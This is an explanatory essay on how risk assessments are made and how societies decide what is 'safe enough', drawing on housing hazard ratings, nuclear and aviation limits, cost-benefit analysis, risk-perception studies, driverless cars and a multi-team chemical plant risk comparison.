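# Risk Assessment as a Social Decision and the Problem of Agreeing on What Is "Safe Enough"

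## What does a risk assessment do, and what does "safe enough" mean?

A risk assessment identifies what could cause harm, estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be, and compares the estimate with a rule about which risks people may take. Engineers and regulators use risk assessment for nuclear power stations, aircraft, oil and gas plants and medical devices, and local officials use a version of it for ordinary houses. More recently, researchers, regulators and AI companies have begun to apply it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Even a precise estimate may not settle whether anyone should take the risk. To call something "safe enough" is to answer that question, and people disagree about how far the estimate can determine the answer.

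### The basic terms

*The Housing Health and Safety Rating System Operating Guidance (Part 1)* (Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, 2026) explains how English councils judge whether a home endangers the people in it. One of its examples is a 1990s house with eight steps in the front garden that residents need to use to reach the front door. The steps have no handrail, their treads are broken and loose, and water pools on them and freezes in winter.

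*Harm* is injury or loss to people, property, society or the environment; here it is a bruise, a broken arm or, rarely, a death. A *hazard* is a possible source of harm, so the steps are a hazard even if nobody ever falls. *Risk* means the possible harms from a hazard together with their probability and severity. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), a founding paper of quantitative risk analysis, illustrates the difference between hazard and risk with the ocean, which is a hazard to everyone who crosses it, though the risk is great in a rowboat and small in a liner.

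*Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, is guidance from two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, for people who write safety standards. It divides the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. On the steps, these correspond to how often someone climbs them, whether a foot slips, and whether there is a rail to grab.

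Safeguards such as a rail reduce the risk but don't eliminate it, and the risk that remains is called the *residual risk*. An *acceptance criterion* is a rule, set in advance, for deciding which risks may be taken. For English housing, the criterion is a score of 1,000 points. The council has a legal duty to act on a hazard that scores 1,000 or more (Category 1) and may choose whether to act on one that scores less (Category 2).

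### The five stages

Standards divide the process into different stages. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) uses five stages adapted from the established standards, and the garden steps fit them well.

| Stage | What happens | The garden steps |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Set the scope and the acceptance criterion | Harm over 12 months to a person aged 60 or over; duty to act at 1,000 points |
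| Identification | Find the hazards and the ways they could cause harm | No handrail, loose treads, ice |
| Analysis | Estimate probability and severity | 1 in 100 a year; about 217 points |
| Evaluation | Compare the estimate with the criterion | 217 is below 1,000: the council may act |
| Mitigation | Reduce the risk, then estimate and compare again | Rail, new treads, drainage; about 109 points |

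The analysis begins with a likelihood. The ministry's volume for assessors, *The Housing Health and Safety Rating System Operating Guidance (Part 2)* (2026), gives the average likelihood of a harmful fall on stairs or steps as 1 in 200 a year for houses built after 1979. This figure covers only falls that could require medical attention, and only people aged 60 and over, the group most vulnerable to such falls. The assessor ignores the actual occupants, so the score does not change when a tenant moves out. In the ministry's example, which involves garden steps, the assessor judges the house worse than average but better than a similar published case scored at 1 in 30. That leaves 1 in 50 and 1 in 100 on the official scale, and the assessor picks 1 in 100 because people use garden steps less often than an internal staircase.

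Next comes severity. The assessor divides the possible outcomes among four classes of harm: extreme (such as death), severe (a serious fracture), serious (a fractured skull) and moderate (a broken finger). For a house of this age the average division is 1, 5, 20 and 74 per cent. A formula then multiplies each percentage by a fixed weight and by the likelihood:

Score = likelihood × (10,000 × extreme + 1,000 × severe + 300 × serious + 10 × moderate)

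With the average percentages, the steps score 1/100 × (10,000 + 5,000 + 6,000 + 740), or about 217. If repairs brought the likelihood back to the average of 1 in 200, the score would fall to about 109. This residual risk is normal for a modern English house. The score also depends heavily on the assessor's judgement of severity. If the assessor thought a fall onto hard edges would cause extreme harm in 10 per cent of cases, with 5, 20 and 65 per cent in the other classes, the same steps would score about 1,117 at the original likelihood of 1 in 100, and the council would have to act.

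Mitigation also has an order of preference. ISO/IEC put inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last, because guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. A gentle slope in place of the steps would therefore rank above a handrail, and a handrail above a warning sign.

The acceptance criterion is set at the first stage, although nobody applies it until the fourth. ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, also requires risk criteria to be defined before risk assessment begins (ISO, 2018). This order matters because a person who already knows the estimate can draw the line wherever it suits them. The housing assessor cannot do this, because the government fixed both the formula and the 1,000-point line in the *Housing Health and Safety Rating System (England) Regulations 2005*. An overhaul of the system in 2026 left the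 line unchanged.

Inspecting the steps could not have produced that line or the weights, which count one extreme harm as equal to a thousand moderate ones. The ministry tells assessors that the cost of repairs and society's tolerance of particular risks are irrelevant to the score. Officials have to consider these earlier, when they choose the weights and the line, or the council has to consider them later, when it chooses what to do. According to the government's *Landlord and agent guide to the Housing Health and Safety Rating System* (2026), a council with a duty to act still chooses among measures that range from an advisory notice to a ban on using the property. It may consider the occupants' views, and it must give written reasons.

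Other industries state their criteria directly as probabilities. Ziosi and colleagues report that in American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Frontier AI developers more often use capabilities as a stand-in for risk, naming one that a system must not reach without extra safeguards.

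### Risk as a set of triplets

The most widely used formal definition of risk comes from Kaplan and Garrick, who worked on nuclear safety. They hold that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. Each answer forms a triplet (*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*), where *sᵢ* is a scenario, *pᵢ* its probability and *xᵢ* the damage it would do. The risk is the whole set:

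*R* = {(*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*)}, for *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

In the same notation, a hazard is the set without the probabilities. In *The Missing Variable*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) analyse safety-critical systems that include AI. They still take the triplet as the traditional definition of risk, but argue that it overlooks how operators, organisations and machines interact.

The garden steps example gives a short list of triplets. The assessor's figures imply 100 harmful falls a year among 10,000 identical houses: 1 extreme, 5 severe, 20 serious and 74 moderate. Adding these up, starting with the extreme falls, gives the probability of harm at or above each level. The yearly probability is 6 in 10,000 for harm that is at least severe, and 26 in 10,000 for harm that is at least serious. Plotted against damage, these running totals form what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve.

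Kaplan and Garrick add two refinements. The first is a response to critics of a large American reactor safety study of 1975, who had objected that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick add an entry to the list for everything the analysts have not thought of, and estimate its probability from the fact that no such event has happened yet. That fact is informative for a type of plant with a long operating history, but it is much weaker evidence about a technology that has existed for two years. The second refinement deals with uncertainty about the frequencies themselves. An analyst who does not know how often a scenario would occur can replace the single number with a probability distribution over possible frequencies, which turns the single curve into a family of curves.

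### Why the average is not enough

Risk is also commonly defined more simply, as the probability of an undesired event multiplied by its consequences, for example in TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk*. The result is an expected value, the average loss over many repetitions. Kaplan and Garrick call this definition misleading, and an example with money shows why.

One venture carries a 1-in-100 chance each year of losing $1 million. Another carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $100 million. The expected yearly loss is $10,000 in both cases:

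1/100 × $1,000,000 = 1/10,000 × $100,000,000 = $10,000

A company with $5 million in reserve could survive the smaller loss several times over, but the larger one would bankrupt it, so it may reasonably accept the first venture and refuse the second. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one loss is about 40 per cent in the first venture and about half of one per cent in the second. A different owner, who could walk away from a bankrupt firm, might therefore prefer the second, and both choices are consistent with the same correct arithmetic.

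The calculation can include such preferences. Let *D* stand for how bad a loss is to the person who bears it. The second venture is then worse whenever *D*($100 million) is more than 100 times *D*($1 million). Kaplan and Garrick allow for this conversion, but they warn that reducing a whole curve to one number discards a great deal of information. The inequality also doesn't determine *D*, so the person who stands to lose, or someone who decides on their behalf, has to specify it.

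The housing score has the same weakness, since it too is a weighted average. A defect that broke one resident in five's finger every year, and never did anything worse, would score 200. The icy steps, which will occasionally kill someone, score 217. A council that looked only at the totals would treat the two as nearly equal. Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026) point out in *Beyond the Triplet* that a single risk value hides the difference between frequent small harms and rare large ones, which matters to insurers and the public. For a similar reason, Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, describes risk by the full probability distribution of outcomes.

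### The decision inside the word "safe"

ISO/IEC define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and tolerable risk as the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". Every product carries some risk, so they call it a misunderstanding to use "safe" to mean free of danger, as people often do in everyday speech. They treat "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. The first edition of their guide already defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", and the *safety* entry in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, has nearly the same wording.

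By this definition, "these steps are safe" means "the risk that remains on these steps is one that our society accepts here". The remaining risk is an estimate, which an inspector can get right or wrong, but accepting it is a decision. Steps can therefore stop being safe even if the steps themselves don't change. ISO/IEC expect this and call for a review of the tolerable level of risk when new technology or knowledge makes further improvement affordable. Besides society's values, the factors they list are the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, the demands a product has to meet, its suitability for its purpose, and cost-effectiveness. They do not say how to weigh these factors or who should do it.

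They also advise writers of standards not to describe things as "safe" where a plainer word will do, since readers may take it as a guarantee. A "safety helmet" should be called a "protective helmet", and a "safe" floor covering should be called "slip resistant".

### Calculation and deliberation

There are two broad views of how to decide what is safe enough. One is that the decision can be derived by calculation. Kaplan and Garrick argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because a rational person takes a risk only for the benefit that comes with it. Even then, the risk is unacceptable if the same benefit is available with less risk, or if a small expense would reduce it. They recommend listing the options, working out the costs, benefits and risks of each, and choosing the option with the best mix. The risk of the chosen option is acceptable, and the risks of the others are unacceptable,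 even if they are smaller. This approach is attractive because it is consistent. Two observers with the same evidence should arrive at the same estimate of risk, and anyone who disputes the choice can be asked which figure is wrong.

The opposing view is that the decision needs deliberation, in which people exchange reasons and may change their minds before anything is settled. Troxell and colleagues accept probability as a proper and necessary tool, but object that it can represent only what someone has already selected. The same chemical store may be a hazard because it could explode, contaminate groundwater, or expose people to small doses for years, and an analyst has to choose among these descriptions before estimating anything. The resulting estimates do not determine why one harm should count for more than another, or how much of a harm people should tolerate. On this view, those choices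 are social and political, and technical expertise alone does not entitle anyone to make them.

The two positions are closer than they first appear. Kaplan and Garrick don't claim that a risk curve alone can show whether a risk is acceptable. When they compare two designs, one less risky but more expensive, they suggest telling the decision-maker the extra cost and asking, "Is it worth it to you?" That question may be enough when one person pays for the safeguard, enjoys the benefit and runs the risk. On the garden steps, the landlord pays for the handrail but the tenant risks falling, so the answer depends on which of them is asked.

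## Can a formula decide how safe is safe enough?

The landlord and the tenant may disagree about the handrail, and asking more people would only produce more answers. A formula seems to offer a way to settle the question, because anyone who entered the estimated risk would get the same verdict, regardless of what they stood to gain.

### The case for calculation

Suppose a public authority has $100 million to spend on safety. Better road junctions would prevent one death for every $2 million, and new filters at a chemical works would prevent one for every $50 million. If the authority splits the money equally, it saves 26 people. If it spends everything on junctions, it saves 50, assuming the last junction prevents as many deaths per dollar as the first. The 24 additional people who would die under the equal split cannot be named in advance and will have no one campaigning for them, so without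 the arithmetic the loss would probably go unnoticed.

Calculation also makes decisions more consistent. An official who applies one rule to every case can't go easy on a company with good lobbyists, or ban a fairly harmless chemical because it has a frightening name. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) find fault with every method they examine in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but they warn that the lack of an adequate method often leads to indecision, inconsistency and dissatisfaction.

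Many philosophers and environmentalists distrust risk-cost-benefit analysis, the most widely used formula of this kind, which Americans have applied to everything from gas terminals to the dye in margarine. *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025) defends the science and blames the political and ethical biases of the people who use it. If that is right, the remedy for a biased analysis is a better analysis, because officials who stop doing the calculations will still have their biases, and outsiders will have one less way to spot them.

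Engineers, psychologists, regulators and economists have each proposed a way to find the rule.

### Reading the answer from the past

Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, published a pioneering attempt to answer this question in the journal *Science* in 1969. According to *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, his central assumption was that society has already reached, by trial and error, an "essentially optimum" balance between the risks and benefits of any activity. If so, accident statistics show which risks people find acceptable. This approach is called *revealed preference* because it infers what people want from what they do.

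Starr estimated the risk of death from various activities and their benefit in money, and plotted one against the other. He drew separate curves for voluntary risks, such as skiing, and involuntary ones, such as those from electric power. Three conclusions followed:

- The public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones that bring the same benefit.
- The acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit may carry eight times the risk.
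- People seem to use the death rate from disease as a yardstick. As the risk of car travel fell to about that level, nearly everyone took it up.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis with Starr's own data and got different curves.

| Data | Starr: if the benefit doubles, the risk rises | Otway and Cohen: if the benefit doubles, the risk rises |
|---|---|---|
| Miners' wages | 8 times | About 2 times (roughly linear) |
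| Voluntary activities | 8 times | About 3.5 times (power of 1.8) |
| Involuntary activities | 8 times | About 64 times (sixth power) |

Starr's results for miners differ from Otway and Cohen's because they count different parts of the wage as the benefit of taking the risk. Starr compared accident rates with the whole wage, but a miner in a perfectly safe mine would still earn something. Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for the basic work, and the remaining pay rises roughly in line with the risk. Even this may attribute too much of the pay to danger, since larger coal mines generally paid more than smaller ones although they had fewer accidents for their size.

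Starr's curve for involuntary risks rested on only four points. One of them, natural hazards, had no measurable benefit, so he had to place it arbitrarily. Without it, three points remain, and a small change in any of them greatly alters the curve. The new curves for voluntary and involuntary risks also cross, so no single ratio separates the two.

The estimates of benefit were uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year for each American, while Otway and Cohen show that another reasonable method gives about $100. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, that tenfold difference changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, as large as the whole gap Starr found between voluntary and involuntary risks. As for the yardstick of disease, Otway and Cohen point out that Americans' real disposable income rose about fourfold as car travel spread, so people may have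 started driving because they could afford to.

Starr's method assumes that people should go on accepting the risks they accepted before. Better data might correct his curves, but they could not supply this value judgement. A miner in a town with one employer may have taken a dangerous job because there was no other. Otway and Cohen add that people chose with imperfect information, and that their choices depended on how large they believed a risk to be, whereas accident records measure how large it was. Starr attached caveats to his results, and Otway and Cohen were more worried about readers who treated the results as laws of human behaviour.

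### Asking people directly

In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues took a more direct approach in a paper called *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* They surveyed 76 people, all members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon or their husbands, on 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, smoking, vaccinations and mountain climbing. Answers to such surveys are called *expressed preferences*.

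*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) describes the design of the earlier study, which Fox-Glassman and Weber copied as closely as they could. Some participants rated each activity's benefit to society, and others rated its risk of death. They gave the lowest item 10 points and scored the rest in proportion, so a score of 200 meant twenty times the benefit or risk of the lowest item. All participants then judged whether each risk was acceptable, too high, or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change. The researchers divided the perceived risk by this factor to get an acceptable risk. For example, an activity that scores 50 for risk and should be five times safer has an acceptable risk of 10. Participants also rated each activity on nine qualities, such as how voluntary and how new the risk was.

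The Oregon participants called the existing risk too high in half of their judgements, acceptable in 40 per cent and lower than necessary in 10 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with Starr's assumption, because people who thought society had already found the right balance would have judged most existing risks acceptable.

Existing risks showed little relation to benefits. Acceptable risks did rise with benefits, as Starr had claimed, but the correlations were only 0.42 among participants who rated risks and 0.31 among those who rated benefits, so differences in benefit accounted for about 18 and 10 per cent of the variation in acceptable risk. The nine qualities formed two main groups, one concerning dread of fatal catastrophes and the other concerning risks that were new, delayed or poorly understood. Slovic and colleagues report that in studies of this kind, control, fairness and the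 potential for catastrophe influence acceptance, as does the voluntariness that Starr emphasised.

The sample was small and came from one civic organisation in one state, whose members the researchers described as "a generally liberal, environmentally minded group". Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013 with 75 American adults recruited online. The new participants ranked the activities in much the same order, with correlations of 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. But they called 66 per cent of the risks acceptable and only 26 per cent too high, and the levels of risk they considered acceptable did not correlate significantly with benefits. Many of the activities had become safer since 1978, which may explain part of the change. Still, a formula would need a stable link between benefit and acceptable risk, and the link found in the first small sample was not significant in the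 second.

The averages also hide disagreement. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), the Oregon participants scored 0.50 on how much each risk should change, and the online participants scored between 0.21 and 0.28. The online group gave handguns the highest risk score, yet their average adjustment factor for handguns was close to 1. Because the researchers used geometric means, that average could mean that people wanted no change, or that one person wanted handguns ten times safer and another would let them become ten times riskier.

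Anyone who wants to turn such answers into an acceptance criterion has to decide whose answers count and how to combine them. Fischhoff and colleagues add in their 1980 report that people may not have settled values about new and complicated hazards, so their answers can depend on details of how the question is asked.

### Fixing a limit in advance

Regulators often set a number and require everyone to meet it. Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour, for the most dangerous kind of failure, is an example. The European and American regulators' guidance explains how engineers arrived at the figure. Serious accidents had happened about once in a million flight-hours, and about a tenth of them came from failures in the aircraft's systems. The engineers then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible failures of this kind, and gave each an equal share:

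1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The limit therefore applies to each type of failure, not to the aircraft as a whole. According to the guidance, the hundred was an arbitrary assumption. Like Starr's method, the calculation makes past experience the standard for the future, since it starts from the accident rate that aviation had already reached. A regulator would struggle to derive a limit for frontier AI this way, because it has no comparable accident record and, as Ziosi and colleagues note, rapid technological change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus.

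Nuclear regulators state risk limits per reactor-year, which means one reactor running for one year. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that the American regulator uses a limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for damage to the reactor core and 1 in a million for a large release of radioactivity. The French limit for core damage is ten times stricter. The choice of unit matters because the total risk grows with the number of reactors. A country with 100 reactors, all at the American limit, should expect core damage about once a century. With 1,000 reactors, it should expect core damage about once a decade, even if every operator complies with the rule. Someone who lives beside one reactor may care only about the limit per reactor, but a government that would have to deal with any accident has reason to care about the total.

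Great Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, sorts risks into three bands by a person's yearly chance of being killed.

| Band | Yearly chance of death | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity should not go ahead, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Tolerable | Between the other two bands | The operator must reduce the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" |
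| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | The regulator does not usually ask for more |

These figures are guidelines, and the legal duty to do what is reasonably practicable applies across all the bands. British regulators use "tolerable" differently from ISO/IEC, which treats it as a synonym of "acceptable". In Britain, a tolerable risk is one that people put up with for the sake of a benefit, as long as someone keeps trying to reduce it.

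Under the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), an operator must adopt a safeguard unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The test dates from a 1949 court judgment about the death of a miner. Britain's nuclear regulator applies the same principle. Operators submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a plant is acceptably safe for its stated use. According to Behrens and Özcan, they must show that any further reduction in risk would cost disproportionately more than it was worth. The regulator judges each plant individually and relies less on numerical limits. It can therefore require cheap improvements even at a plant that already meets every limit, but operators may find it harder to predict whether they will be treated alike.

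The bands also contain value judgements. The upper limit for workers is ten times that for the public, presumably because workers receive wages and have some choice about the job. Starr's curves show a 1,000-fold gap between voluntary and involuntary risks. Accident records alone cannot show which ratio is fair, or whether there should be any gap.

### Putting a price on a life

Cost-benefit analysis compares costs with benefits instead of setting a fixed limit. The analyst expresses every consequence in money and recommends a safeguard if its total benefits are greater than its total costs. For example, a safeguard that costs $40 million and would save five lives costs $8 million per life. It passes if the analyst values a life at $10 million, because the benefits come to $50 million, but fails at $5 million, because they come to only $25 million. Two analysts who agree about the cost, the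 engineering and the number of deaths can therefore recommend opposite decisions if they value a life differently.

Economists usually infer the value of a life from people's choices about small risks. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds 1 in 10,000 to their yearly chance of death. Together they receive $10 million a year for a risk expected to kill one of them, so the implied value of a life is $10 million. The analyst has to work out how much of a wage is compensation for danger, a problem that Otway and Cohen also found in Starr's similar comparison of miners' wages and accidents. Surveys can supply a value instead, but they have the difficulties of expressed preferences.

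The British duty favours safety. If "grossly disproportionate" meant, for example, more than twice the benefit, an operator who valued a life at $5 million would have to spend up to $10 million to save one. The operator would then have to adopt the safeguard at $8 million per life, although it failed the ordinary comparison. Any factor above one reflects the view that an operator who creates a risk should pay more than the value of removing it.

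The result also depends on when the lives are saved. Economists often discount future benefits, and at 3 per cent a year, five lives saved thirty years from now count as about two lives today. The same safeguard then costs roughly $19 million per life and fails at either value. Someone who thinks a death in thirty years is just as bad as a death tomorrow will reject this calculation, even if they accept discounting money.

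Analysts also have to decide whether one accident that kills 100 people is worse than 100 accidents that kill one person each. Slovic and colleagues discuss a common proposal to set the social cost of an accident with *N* deaths at *N* to the power *α*. If *α* is 1, only the total number of deaths matters. If *α* is 1.2, an accident that kills 100 people counts as much as about 251 separate deaths. An authority that used the higher figure would spend more on preventing disasters and less on preventing small accidents, and it might accept more deaths overall in exchange for fewer disasters.

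Slovic and colleagues doubt that any simple function of the number of deaths would be adequate. Their main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which killed nobody immediately but greatly affected the structure and prospects of the whole nuclear industry. A formula based on deaths would have put its social cost at or near zero, whatever the value of *α*. They suggest that such accidents also matter because of what people learn from them about possible future trouble.

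*The realities of risk-cost-benefit analysis* (2015), a review in *Science*, identifies two kinds of subjective judgement in every formal analysis, ethical ones in setting its terms and scientific ones in carrying it out. The value of a life, the discount rate and *α* are all ethical judgements, so blaming biased users is only a partial defence of the method. An honest and careful analyst would avoid many errors, but would still have to choose whether to value a life at $5 million or $10 million before calculating an answer. The review still considers formal analysis a valuable aid to people who understand its limits. When the values are written down, the authority in the first example can at least see that it is choosing between 26 lives and 50.

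### When everyone accepts the estimate

People who agree completely about the risk of a new system, such as a drug, a driverless car or an AI model, can still disagree about whether to release it. Let *p* be the probability that the system is unsafe, *L* the loss from releasing an unsafe system, and *B* the loss from withholding a safe one, such as the harm to patients who go without a good drug.

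Releasing the system brings an expected loss of *pL*. Withholding it brings an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*B*, because withholding is a mistake only if the system is safe. Release is the better choice when

*pL* < (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as *p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*)

Suppose everyone agrees that *p* is 3 per cent. Anna thinks releasing an unsafe system would be nine times as bad as withholding a safe one, so *L* = 9*B*. Her limit is 1/10, or 10 per cent, and she releases the system. Ben thinks releasing an unsafe system would be 99 times as bad, so his limit is 1/100, or 1 per cent, and he refuses. They reach different decisions even though neither has made a mistake in the arithmetic or misread the evidence.

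More research may not help them agree. If new tests reduced *p* from 3 to 2 per cent, Anna would still release the system and Ben would still refuse. They agree only when *p* is below 1 per cent or above 10 per cent. In practice they might also disagree about *p* itself.

The formula can also be used to work out what a decision implies about the relative size of the losses. At 3 per cent, the two expected losses are equal when *L* is about 32 times *B*. Someone who releases the system is therefore acting as if an unsafe release would be less than about 32 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Critics can ask whether that person believes this, which is more useful than asking whether the system is "safe".

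Even people with the same values can reach different decisions if they bear different shares of the loss. Suppose that *L* is 99*B* for society. A company would lose the full benefit *B* from a delay but would pay for only one-eleventh of the damage from an accident, so its own loss from an accident would be 9*B*. If it considers only its own interests, it will make Anna's choice, while the people who would bear the rest of the damage have reason to make Ben's.

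### Options and risks

*Acceptable Risk*, a 1981 book by the five researchers who wrote the 1980 report, argues that, strictly speaking, people accept options that come with risks, not the risks themselves. A patient may agree to an operation with a 5 per cent chance of death if the alternative is to die of the disease within a year. The same patient would refuse a cosmetic operation with the same risk. If an equally effective drug with a 1 per cent risk later becomes available, the first operation becomes unacceptable, although it is no more dangerous than before.

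Fischhoff and colleagues conclude that no single number can express the acceptable risk for a society, because the choice depends on the alternatives, values and beliefs people consider. Kaplan and Garrick also held that a risk is acceptable only as part of the best available option. But Fischhoff and colleagues draw attention to who lists the options. They observe that the definition of the problem often controls the decision, and that arguments over definitions lie behind some of the most bitter political disputes.

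Anna and Ben, for example, considered only two options, release and refusal. Suppose that another month of testing would catch five in six unsafe systems and never reject a safe one, but would lose 0.05*B* through delay. The chance of releasing an unsafe system would fall from 3 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The expected losses, in units of *B*, would be as follows.

| Option | Anna (*L* = 9*B*) | Ben (*L* = 99*B*) |
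|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.27 | 2.97 |
| Withhold | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Test for a month, then decide | 0.095 | 0.545 |

Both now prefer the test, though neither has changed their values. Someone who asked only whether a 3 per cent risk was acceptable would have missed this option. A third option won't always settle a dispute, however. If the test cost 0.5*B*, Anna would go back to releasing at once and Ben would go back to refusing.

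Fischhoff and colleagues sort the methods for deciding what is safe enough into three kinds. One relies on professional judgement, one uses the past as a guide, as Starr did, and one uses formal analysis, such as cost-benefit analysis. They judge the methods by seven objectives, including logical soundness, practicality and political acceptability, and find that none is always reliable. Each method also tends to favour particular interests and solutions. Fischhoff and colleagues therefore regard the choice of method as political in itself, because it favours one view of who should hold power and which concerns should count.

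Fischhoff and colleagues support two steps that someone who favours calculation might propose, adding more options to the analysis and publishing its values. They say that debates become much clearer when people try to separate facts from values, but they doubt that anyone can separate the two completely, since people's values affect which facts they look for and how they interpret them. The analysis of a chemical works will contain no figure for the smell if nobody thought it worth measuring. They therefore recommend using several methods together, repeating analyses in response to criticism, and involving the public.

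### One target or several: driverless cars

A single target for driverless cars might be that they cause no more harm per mile than human drivers do. Phil and Junko point out in *Defining Safe Enough for AVs*, a podcast on autonomous vehicles, that even this comparison has to specify which car, which driver and which roads. A new driverless taxi will look safer when compared with the average car on the road, which is older and has fewer safety features, than when compared with another new car.

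Phil and Junko also argue that overall statistics are not enough. Suppose that human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, 80 in cars and 20 on foot, and that a driverless fleet replacing them would kill 80, 45 in cars and 35 on foot. Total deaths would fall by 20 per cent, so the fleet would meet the single target, but pedestrian deaths would rise by 75 per cent. Phil and Junko call such a concentration of danger a "risk hot spot", and they object to shifting risk onto vulnerable people. They give the historical example of air bags, which disproportionately harmed women.

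Instead of one target, they propose that a car must meet several requirements. It should be at least as safe as a human driver overall, avoid reckless driving, conform to industry safety standards and keep out of the way of fire engines, and someone should be accountable when it breaks the rules of the road. A good record does not excuse recklessness in a human driver, who still has to answer for driving through a red light after thirty years without an accident. They add that the trouble with driverless taxis in San Francisco had little to do with overall risk figures. The size of the improvement also matters to them, and if a car is only 10 per cent safer than human drivers, the other requirements are very important.

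The difference from a single target is partly mathematical. A single score allows a gain in one place to make up for a loss in another, and the analyst can adjust the exchange rate. If each pedestrian death counts *w* times as much as the death of someone in a car, the fleet in the example is better than human drivers when

45 + 35*w* < 80 + 20*w*

This holds as long as *w* is less than about 2.3. Someone who gives pedestrian deaths three times the weight, perhaps because pedestrians get no benefit from the car that hits them, could use the same kind of single score and reject the fleet. A separate limit of 20 pedestrian deaths is stricter, because the fleet would then fail no matter how many lives it saved inside cars.

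Applying the pedestrian limit this strictly can increase total deaths. If the city kept the fleet off the roads for a year because of the limit, 15 fewer pedestrians and 35 more people in cars would die. A supporter of the single target can fairly ask what the city would tell the families of those 35. The city's best reply may be to propose another option, such as lower speeds near crossings, which might meet the pedestrian limit and keep most of the safety gain.

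Phil and Junko define acceptable safety as meeting the threshold requirements of all stakeholders, meaning everyone who makes, uses, regulates or profits from the cars, or may be harmed by them. But enough requirements might rule out every car, and would certainly rule out human drivers. Before anyone can apply this test, someone has to decide who counts as a stakeholder and how strict a limit each may set.

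## How much does a risk estimate depend on who makes it?

Real analysts seldom start from a shared figure, as Anna and Ben did when they both put the chance of an unsafe system at 3 per cent and disagreed only about what to do. When separate teams have assessed the same industrial plant, their estimates for a single accident have sometimes differed by factors of hundreds or thousands, which is enough to change whether the plant meets a regulator's limit.

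### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

The best evidence comes from two European exercises in which several teams separately assessed the same ammonia store and the organisers compared their results. Eleven teams took part in the earlier exercise, from 1988 to 1990. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, a consultancy and a Dutch ministry planned to run the same software independently to show how much the results depended on the people and how much on the method. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) report in *ASSURANCE* that the teams' final results differed greatly, but that the organisers could not trace the causes in enough detail.

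A second exercise, the ASSURANCE project of 1998 to 2001, aimed to trace them. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes the project. Seven teams from public bodies, research institutes, a university and a consultancy assessed a plant with a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten smaller pressurised tanks, and places for ships and trucks to unload. All the teams received the same documents and the same answers to their questions, and all could visit the site. The organisers invented the plant's surroundings to keep it anonymous, and made the population denser than the real one.

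Six of the teams estimated how often each specified accident would happen. The table gives their lowest and highest estimates for some of these accidents, with the ratio between the two. The last column gives the ratio after the organisers had made everyone use the same basic inputs, such as pipe lengths and the number of truck deliveries a year.

| Accident | Lowest and highest yearly estimates | Ratio, own inputs | Ratio, common inputs |
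|---|---|---|---|
| Break in a 10-inch pipe | 1 in 50 million; 1 in 2,500 | 20,000 | 6 |
| Break in a 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 1 in 29 million; 1 in 4,300 | 6,800 | 44 |
| Failure at the truck unloading arm | 1 in 6.7 million; 1 in 270 | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Failure at the ship unloading arm | 1 in 240,000; 1 in 170 | 1,400 | 615 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 1 in 670 million; 1 in 4.3 million | 150 | 3,100 |

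Much of the disagreement about pipes arose because the teams assumed different pipe lengths and hours of use. For the 8-inch pipe that feeds the plant, two teams used nearly the same failure rate, about one break a year for every 10 million metres. But one counted 50 metres of pipe and the other 966, so they estimated 5 and 95 breaks per million years. A third team counted only 10 metres but produced the highest estimate, 210, because it included damage from outside impacts, which made up most of its total. Once the organisers fixed the lengths and hours of use, most of the gap closed.

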